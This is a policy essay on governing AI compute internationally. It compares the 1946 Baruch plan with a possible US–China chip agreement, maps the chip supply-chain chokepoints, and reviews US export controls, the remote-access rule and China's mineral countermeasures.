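The first attempt to control atomic weapons by international agreement faced all of these obstacles. In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented an American plan. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

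Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, then work out the controls. The veto would remain. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled because it could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

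Mutual fear explains part of the dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while America still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required America to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. But it is doubtful that reassurance would have been enough, as it would be in a stag hunt, because neither government seems to have been waiting for a reason to trust the other. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States carried out a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

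Atomic technology was hard to inspect, but controlling it was not hopeless. A State Department report of March 1946, on which Baruch drew, had concluded that the routes to atomic power and to a bomb were largely the same, and that inspectors alone could not catch every violation. The authority was therefore to own the dangerous plants. But atomic energy had almost no civilian uses in 1946, and few firms or ministries depended on it. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, the problem should have been solvable, and states did accept nuclear inspections in later decades.

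Secrecy was a more serious obstacle. Foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union would have seen how badly the war had damaged it, and could have located targets for American bombers. In 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic inspections of declared atomic sites, but Western governments thought these too limited to catch a hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman describe this gap, in which one side offers less access than the other needs.

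The plan's terms would have divided the two governments even if inspection had been harmless. After destroying its bombs, the United States would still have known how to make them, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it learned. Because the plan was meant to be permanent, so was that disadvantage, and Moscow had strong reasons to delay until it had its own bomb. Washington was in no hurry either, since General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. Fearon's argument about lasting agreements therefore explains the failure best, though the inspection problem explains it nearly as well. The evidence doesn't fully separate the two causes, because either could have been enough to prevent agreement.

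A compute agreement could produce a similar dispute over which side acts first. Washington would probably want to inspect Chinese data centres before it relaxed its export controls, and Beijing would want the controls lifted before it showed an adversary how many chips it had. The gap between the two countries is smaller than the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. China already owns many AI chips and trains models close to the best American ones, so a freeze would leave it behind but still with substantial AI capability.

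## Where advanced AI chips are made and who can withhold them

The United States can demand inspections as a condition of lifting its export controls, but only as long as China wants chips that the United States and its allies can refuse to sell. This leverage depends on how few firms can make each part of an AI chip and how soon China could do without those firms.

### From design to data centre

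Nvidia, in California, designs AI chips but has no factory that can make them, and neither do Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres. All three rely on foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

The foundry prints the circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto a disc of silicon, or wafer. Finer features need shorter wavelengths. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, while older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. After months of printing, etching and coating, the foundry cuts the wafer into small rectangles, or dies.

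Logic dies do the arithmetic, but ordinary memory can't feed them data fast enough. Most leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory through a base of very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM in this way, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Server makers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta build the finished chips into racks, which data centre operators install.

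The scarcest component limits how many chips a company can finish. If it has enough logic dies for a million chips but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 300,000, it can finish only 300,000.

*What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (Lahiri) reports the latest foundry market shares, and SamMobile (2026) reports those for HBM. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes ASML's monopoly and TSMC's lead in packaging, and Epoch AI estimates what the large cloud companies own. Nvidia's share is the least reliable number here because it comes from BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a second-hand summary of Stanford University's annual survey.

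| Stage | Leading firms | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon (United States); Huawei (China) | Nvidia: over 60% of the world's AI compute in 2025 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 75%, 6% and 5% of foundry revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18%, second quarter of 2026 |
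| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan) | TSMC dominant; nobody else matches its scale |
| Installation | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (United States) | Together own 71% of AI compute, end of 2025 |

TSMC's 75 per cent share covers all foundry work, including cheap chips for cars and televisions. TSMC makes almost all of the advanced logic chips that AI needs. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects it to take 44 per cent of a wider market that also includes companies making chips of their own design. Its share of foundry work alone has risen from 65 per cent in the second quarter of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research, so the AI boom has made fabrication more concentrated.

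### Why money is not enough

A new foundry has to learn how to make chips that work. Dust and small errors ruin some dies on every wafer, and large dies are more likely to contain a flaw. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies, or yield, is roughly

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. AI chips use some of the largest dies in the industry, so a mediocre factory does especially badly with them:

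| Defects per cm² (invented rates) | Yield of a 4 cm² die | Yield of a 6.65 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4% |

The two areas roughly match those of the logic dies in Huawei's 2026 and 2025 chips. Huawei shrank the die as it came to depend more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and Epoch AI thinks poor yields are the likely reason for the smaller die.

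A foundry reduces its defects mainly by making chips in large numbers and finding out which of several hundred steps went wrong. This requires big orders, which designers prefer to give to a foundry whose yields are already good. Samsung has been stuck in this cycle for years despite its wealth. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung and Intel both brought chips from the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But Samsung is still trying to raise its yields, and its share of the foundry market has fallen from 10 per cent to about 6 in little more than two years.

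Lithography takes even longer to master. An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at tiny droplets of molten tin, then directs it with mirrors that the German firm Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but foundries began using EUV to make chips in volume only around 2019. A competitor would have to reproduce the work of both ASML and its suppliers.

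China's national chip fund can pay for factories and engineers, but nobody will sell China an EUV machine. SMIC prints fine patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the method costs more and gets harder as the features shrink.

### Which stages are chokepoints

A stage of supply is a chokepoint if it has few suppliers, buyers have no quick substitute, and a government can direct the suppliers. The last condition matters because a monopolist can charge high prices on its own but has little reason to turn away a paying customer unless a government makes it do so.

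EUV lithography meets all three conditions most clearly. ASML is the only supplier, China has no working substitute, and the Dutch government decides which exports to license. The US government also has influence because ASML makes the EUV machines' light source in San Diego.

Fabrication is also a chokepoint. Samsung and Intel could take over some of TSMC's work, but not most of it and not soon. Taiwan's government has legal authority over TSMC but would find it hard to use against American wishes, because Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and TSMC relies on American customers and tools.

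High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from three large suppliers under the South Korean and US governments. The two governments therefore need some coordination to cut off a buyer, and a cutoff works only until China's own memory makers can replace those suppliers. Advanced packaging is a weaker chokepoint than TSMC's position suggests. According to SemiMedia, two other Taiwanese packaging firms, ASE and SPIL, were already taking overflow orders for AI chips in 2025. Huawei also expects most of its performance gains through 2028 to come from larger dies and packages that China can produce itself.

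China has a substitute for foreign chip designers in Huawei, which can design AI chips but struggles to get good ones made. When analysts took apart its leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Refusing to sell China Nvidia's chips therefore works much better if foreign foundries and memory makers also refuse to supply Huawei.

Assembling servers is the easiest stage to replace, because many firms can do it. Renting out finished chips is moderately hard to replace. The US government can give orders to the five big cloud companies, but a customer they turn away can look for a smaller provider or try to buy chips.

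No state controls every stage of production. The United States leads in design and cloud services but gets its EUV machines from the Netherlands, most of its advanced chips from Taiwan and most of its HBM from South Korea. China dominates none of the stages in the table, although it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs. None of the US, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could make advanced chips alone, but each could badly damage the supply.

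Together, those four governments could count every new advanced chip without consulting Beijing, but Beijing would then have no reason to help count the chips it already has or makes itself.

### Watching a hub and closing it

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments gain this kind of power. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can observe what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks under European law and American pressure.

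Governments can use firms in the chip supply chain both to monitor production and to deny supply. TSMC knows how many dies it makes for each designer, and ASML has a good idea of where its machines are because it services them. An agreement on compute would mostly need this kind of information. Export controls use the same firms to cut off a buyer.

Cutting off access to a supplier or network makes it less useful for monitoring. SWIFT's records are useful only while people send money through SWIFT, and a buyer who loses access to TSMC has a strong reason to build a supply chain that TSMC cannot observe. If SMIC makes a chip and a Chinese firm combines it with Chinese memory, the chip does not appear in any Taiwanese or Korean company's records. If Washington later wanted an agreement that counted China's chips, its earlier controls would have made them harder to count.

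A hub also knows less about whom it supplies than its position suggests. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, yet TSMC's dies ended up in Huawei's chips. TSMC could have supplied them unknowingly, because a foundry knows who places an order but may not learn who is behind it.

### Who holds the chips already sold

Control over production affects who can get new chips. An agreement would also have to deal with the chips already in data centres, which are distributed quite differently from production.

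Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI's earlier count of large computing clusters, for May 2025, gave the United States a similar share but put China at 15 per cent. Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain, but the size of individual sites also suggests a large US lead. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

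Ownership is also concentrated, and the share held by the five American cloud and internet companies rose from 63 per cent at the start of 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. But a chip's owner and user can be in different countries, and the chip itself in a third. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits those chips to the cloud companies that own them. If an American company might install its chips in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in China, an agreement that assigned compute by owner would credit them to the United States, while one that assigned it by location would credit them to Malaysia.

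The US government could learn about most of the world's AI compute by questioning five companies, all subject to US law. It needs much less foreign help to find out where chips went than to control how they are made.

While chip sales are growing, a government that can withhold new chips can quickly shrink another country's share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 per cent, of all the computing power ever sold. A country with 10 per cent of the world's stock that received no new chips for a year would fall to 4 per cent, even if it kept every chip it had. If sales stopped growing, the same embargo would take many years to have that effect. Withholding chips is therefore more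 powerful during the boom than it would be in a mature industry, which gives governments that can do it a reason not to bargain that power away.

### How long the concentration will last

China's output of AI chips is rising quickly but remains small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power, Huawei's expected output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's share is under 4 per cent and could shrink even as its factories expand, because world sales of computing power are growing faster than its production.

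China's lag in chip fabrication looks likely to last. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects the ratio to stay near two until 2030 because it doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before then. Some evidence points to an earlier date. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely. ASML's history suggests that a prototype is a long way from a machine that a foundry can run all day.

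Memory is where China is catching up fastest. The Chinese firm CXMT raised its share of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Stacking that memory into HBM is harder. Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how far it has to go:

| Chips | Source of memory |
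|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM |
| 430,000 | Old stocks of Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six will have Chinese HBM. But Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. HBM will probably be the first of today's chokepoints to ease, leaving weaker logic dies as Huawei's main limitation.

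Other estimates are more optimistic about China. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum, expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for advanced HBM by 2028 and for AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It cites an almost fourteenfold rise in Huawei's AI chip revenue over nine quarters, but agrees that processors are the hardest part because China lacks EUV machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 per cent. It estimates that the Chinese chips are five to ten years behind, while Epoch estimates three to four years.

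These forecasts partly address different questions. China could fill most of its own data centres with Chinese chips and still produce a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power. The weaker chips may be good value for some work. On Epoch's assumed prices, Huawei's best 2026 chip moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters a great deal when a model is generating text. Epoch's evidence is stronger on whether China can match American compute, because it counts memory and dies and doesn't rely on sales. Futurum's optimism is more plausible as a forecast of when an embargo could no longer halt Chinese AI. China might reach that point by about 2028 and remain far behind in total compute.

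Chip production is spreading beyond Taiwan, but mostly within one company, TSMC. UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* reports that TSMC received 5.1 billion dollars in subsidies from the United States, Japan, Germany and China in the first nine months of 2026. Its first Arizona plant, announced in 2020, began commercial production at the end of 2024 and already makes Blackwell chips. A second Arizona plant is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, by which time TSMC will be preparing a process two generations newer. The Dresden plant, also due in 2027, will mainly serve carmakers and industry.

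TSMC has committed $265 billion to its American expansion. The new plants will put more of its production under American law and out of reach of a war in the Taiwan Strait. They will not add a supplier, however, and they will still need Dutch machines and, for most AI chips, Korean memory. Epoch AI estimates that China is already 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of chips. That gap is likely to widen as the Arizona plants produce more.

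## National chip controls as a substitute for agreement

Since October 2022 the United States has used its position in the chip supply chain to keep advanced chips out of China, without needing Beijing's consent. These controls may have made a treaty seem less necessary to Washington and less trustworthy to Beijing. But they may also preserve the leverage Washington would need to get an agreement at all.

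### From the first chip rules to the diffusion rule

The rules of 7 October 2022 restricted sales of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, as recounted in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. At first a chip needed a licence only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept its A100 chip's arithmetic speed, cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800.

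A year later the bureau replaced its test of connection speed with one of performance density, or processing power relative to chip size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal commentary. It also expanded the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop chips reaching China through intermediaries, and extended the controls to more chipmaking machines, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

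The aims of the controls also broadened. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the early rules as limits on chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. American officials still cited national security, but trying to hold back a whole industry also affects civilian companies and makes China's complaint of containment harder to dismiss.

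In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with better terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how many chips others could receive. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the rule also controlled the weights of advanced models. It would have given the US government a fairly complete record of where large shipments of new chips went, which is much of what an international register would contain. But other countries would have had no say in the limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

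### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the American export limits. It does arithmetic at only about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but moves data to and from memory slightly faster, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

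In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. His administration approved the exports about a month later, on conditions that included adequate supply for American buyers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The US government would collect a 25 per cent tariff.

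Few of the chips seem to have reached China, and for much of 2026 the main obstacle to H200 sales was the Chinese government. Nvidia told American regulators in August 2026 that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products. In early September, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that China had not accepted Trump's offer (IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026)). On 19 September, Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) found that the licensed chips were still not moving. Nvidia took a 400-million-dollar charge for unsold stock because of the delay. Beijing has since let a small number of companies buy limited quantities, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

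### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips could apparently still rent them. In the years after the first controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its rules did not cover such services because the provider ships nothing to the user.

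The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force three days later, closes most of this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to a "significant volume" of compute. The rule also covers access by companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

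National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. To get a chip's total, the bureau multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 758

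That many H100s would take about eight months to train the example model with 70 billion weights, while ten thousand would take eighteen days. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent a useful amount of compute, but not enough to keep pace with the leading companies. The limit adds up capacity only within one data centre or across "linked" ones, so it may restrict inference less than training.

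The control still applies after a chip is sold. A Malaysian data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need American permission, and centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters must keep records of how the centres check who owns their customers. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, unless an American company buys the chips and reports on them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, unless they involve only preapproved companies. Israeli chip designers face disruption because they cannot qualify for the easier treatment that companies from closer partners receive when ordering from a foundry. Even a country friendly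 to Washington can therefore have a chip industry that depends on American permission.

The bureau's legal authority is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, a position that would surprise many companies that thought they were complying.

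### China's countermeasures

China can withhold minerals that go into chips and weapons, though it cannot cut the United States off from advanced chips. Since 2023 each country has restricted exports to the other and sometimes eased the restrictions in return for concessions.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| August 2023 | | Begins licensing exports of gallium and germanium |
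| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and blocks the H20 | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Broadens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries | Suspends the mineral ban and the additional rare-earth controls |
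| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures but extends its suspensions into January |

China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to American estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). According to the same article, China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

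On 17 November 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning that Washington was applying its law outside its territory (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). That description is hard to dispute, because the rule requires a Malaysian company to get American approval for certain customers.

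A week later China extended its suspension of the mineral ban, but only until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that licensing requirements and a ban on sales to American military users remain. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing is showing restraint because it wants to stop further American controls. She says new rare-earth restrictions would destroy the truce while China still has sympathetic officials in Washington to negotiate with.

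The exchange of November 2025 shows that export controls are negotiable, which matters for compute governance. The American rule on subsidiaries was a security measure, yet Washington suspended it for a year after trade talks (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The two sides obtained temporary relief from each other's restrictions, and neither had to disclose or limit its own chips.

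### How the power to withhold could delay agreement

Concentrated chip supply may delay international governance. A state that can withhold chips on its own has less need of a treaty. Its rival may come to see proposals for compute governance as another form of containment and build its own supply. As that supply grows, the chokepoints that might have supported an agreement would become less effective.

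American behaviour in November supports the first part. When officials concluded that Chinese companies were getting around the controls through foreign data centres, they issued a new control rather than using the dialogue they had just created with Beijing to ask how much compute its companies rented abroad. Still, the controls may not be what is preventing a treaty. A president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins would probably reject a shared limit even if he had no means of withholding chips. The controls also don't do everything that a treaty would. They don't reveal what China does with the chips it makes or help prevent an accident at an American company.

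The evidence that Beijing connects AI safety with containment is strongest for 2024. At the Geneva talks that May, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the removal of American chip controls, according to former Biden officials cited by The Korea Times. By September 2026, China was willing to start an AI dialogue with most of the controls still in place, which suggests that they no longer prevent talks. This is weaker evidence about China's willingness to limit compute, because neither government has publicly proposed limits. The Chinese press's hostile reaction to Amodei's essay also suggests that Beijing might respond badly to an American proposal for a cap.

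China's drive to build its own supply is well documented, though it predates the controls. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21 per cent from 34 per cent the year before. Tom's Hardware gives a higher figure for Nvidia alone, which suggests that analysts count this market differently. Beijing's limits on the H200 are even better evidence of the drive, because a government that merely lacked foreign chips would have welcomed the offer. The limits would make more sense if Beijing feared a future cutoff and wanted to guarantee its own chipmakers a market.

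The loss of American leverage could at first make an agreement easier. Let f be the share of the advanced chips China wants that the United States and its partners can still withhold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the controls is worth 10f to the United States and an agreement replacing them is worth 6. For China, ending the controls is worth 10f, and accepting the required inspections is a loss of 4. Both countries would then prefer an agreement when f is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, the controls still work too well for the United States to give them up, and below 0.4, China would gain too little from ending them to accept inspections.

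If China loses 7 from inspections, it accepts only when f is above 0.7, and no value is acceptable to both governments. An agreement that also capped American compute would give Beijing another reason to sign and widen the range. Concentrated supply can therefore delay an agreement without preventing one, but the delay is dangerous for anyone who wants a treaty, because the two governments could pass through the favourable period without noticing it.

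### What the controls may preserve

Supporters of the controls answer that if China had bought freely since 2022, it would own far more advanced chips, the American lead would be smaller, and Washington would have less to offer in return for inspections. The Chinese demand at Geneva supports this view by showing that Beijing wanted the controls lifted enough to make AI safety conditional on it. But it also shows that an opportunity was missed or rejected. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks China has since become more confident of doing without American chips. If he is right, Washington probably had more leverage in 2024 than it has now.

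Chip and equipment restrictions affect China's incentives differently. Withholding chips gives Huawei customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia, but Huawei's suppliers are limited in what they can make without the restricted equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the equipment controls were crucial to the American technological edge. In theory, Washington could keep China dependent by selling it finished chips while withholding the machines to make them. But the H200 episode exposed the weakness of this approach, which works only if China is willing to rely on American chips.

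Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that banning chip sales pushes China to develop its own industry, whereas Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that sales would boost that industry. China's growing self-sufficiency under the controls gives some support to Huang's claim, though nobody can observe how fast its industry would have grown without them. Huang also claims that access would keep China reliant on American technology, but Beijing rationed access when Washington offered it, which is evidence against that claim.

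Some of the leverage belongs to other governments. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published a proposal for a coalition of democracies. If the governments that control the chokepoints set rules together, buyers would find fewer gaps, and a change in American policy would matter less. Congress is considering a more coercive approach in the Match Act, which would require allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to align with American limits on chipmaking equipment. A coalition could develop shared records of chips, which China might later join. Until then it would govern only its members and the buyers they supplied, and Beijing would have good reason to see it as a broader effort to contain China.

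The remote-access rule may also create some of the records an agreement would need. Data centres around the world now have to find out who uses large numbers of American chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that operators there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An international inspectorate could one day use such records, but Chinese customers could avoid appearing in them by switching to Chinese chips.

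### Sellers, buyers and a divided administration

Nvidia has a large financial interest in weaker controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained that a Chinese market worth 50 billion dollars is "effectively closed to U.S. industry". The US government's share of H200 revenue gives it a smaller interest in the same sales. Chinese companies are divided. AI developers want the best chips they can get, while Huawei and Cambricon gain customers when American chips are unavailable. Beijing favored the domestic chipmakers when it capped purchases of the H200.

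Within the Trump administration, the Commerce Department has favoured sales and the Treasury has wanted tighter limits. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, August and November, and that Lutnick stalled it. Lutnick reportedly warned that new controls would start a trade war with China, while Bessent, Rubio, Greer and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pressed for them. The account rests on six unnamed sources, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But Commerce's announcement of the remote-access rule supports the account's main point, because it states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*,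 2026).

On the day of the announcement, Trump said one side of the disagreement held that "you don't want to insult China" and the other wanted to "do what you have to do". He would not call either view wrong (Horsley, 2026, *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*).

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It could act without China's consent because American companies design most of the leading chips. It still needed help from allies, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. National controls are quicker to adopt than a treaty, but they are also easier to reverse. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it. The controls may also make an international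 agreement harder to reach, since China sees them as an attempt to hold back its development.

On 1 December Huang answered questions from House committees for nearly 12 hours. He said the White House had solicited Nvidia's reported $25 million donation towards Trump's ballroom, according to the Republican chairman's account in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). This gives opponents of chip sales in both parties another reason to want the president to lose control over those sales, though it does not prove that the money influenced policy.

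Congress may limit the administration's discretion over chip controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists Senate proposals to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and to have Commerce track chips after export. Democrats, who take control in January, have signalled that they will press for stricter enforcement. Limits on the administration's discretion would make it harder for Washington to offer to lift controls in exchange for inspections. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether Trump could keep such a promise and whether his successor would honour it.

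### Keeping chips out of the AI talks

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said on 25 September, the day after Trump received Xi at the White House, that America's best chips were not part of the trade negotiations. He called them "the crown jewels of American technology" and said conversations about them were "not really happening", according to Reuters' *Details on our trade talks with China to come Monday* (2026). The Korea Times reports that Greer also attended the 20 September meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng, and said nobody raised export controls during its discussion of AI safety either.

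This is an American account, though China's published list of eight results from the summit doesn't mention export controls. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks Beijing probably sought private assurances against new restrictions. He adds that neither government would admit to progress on export controls, because that could look like a concession at home.

Leaving chip controls out made the AI dialogue easier to start. In Geneva, progress on AI safety had depended on a Chinese request that the Biden administration would not grant. In 2026 the two sides could set up an incident channel without settling who may buy which chips. The separation also held during a dispute in November. China's commerce ministry said that the remote-access rule violated the leaders' understandings, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that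 the dispute might affect the first AI dialogue, but Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI two days later.

American negotiators have kept export controls off the agenda. This rules out the most obvious bargain over compute, in which China would accept inspections and the United States would relax its controls. It also makes a simple exchange of chip inventories much riskier for Beijing. Some of the advanced chips in China were smuggled in, and an honest declaration would help American investigators trace the sellers and close the routes. Chinese officials would want a promise that Washington would not use the inventory this way, but that promise would itself be a concession on export controls.

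## Proposed international agreements on compute

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a limit on compute, so the detailed designs come from researchers. One design would ban training runs above a fixed size. Another would reserve advanced chips for countries that accept inspection, as nuclear treaties do with reactor fuel and equipment. A third would form a club of countries whose cloud companies all monitor their largest customers under the same rules. The designs differ in which countries must join before they can start, which matters while the United States refuses to discuss chips with China.

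### A ban on large training runs

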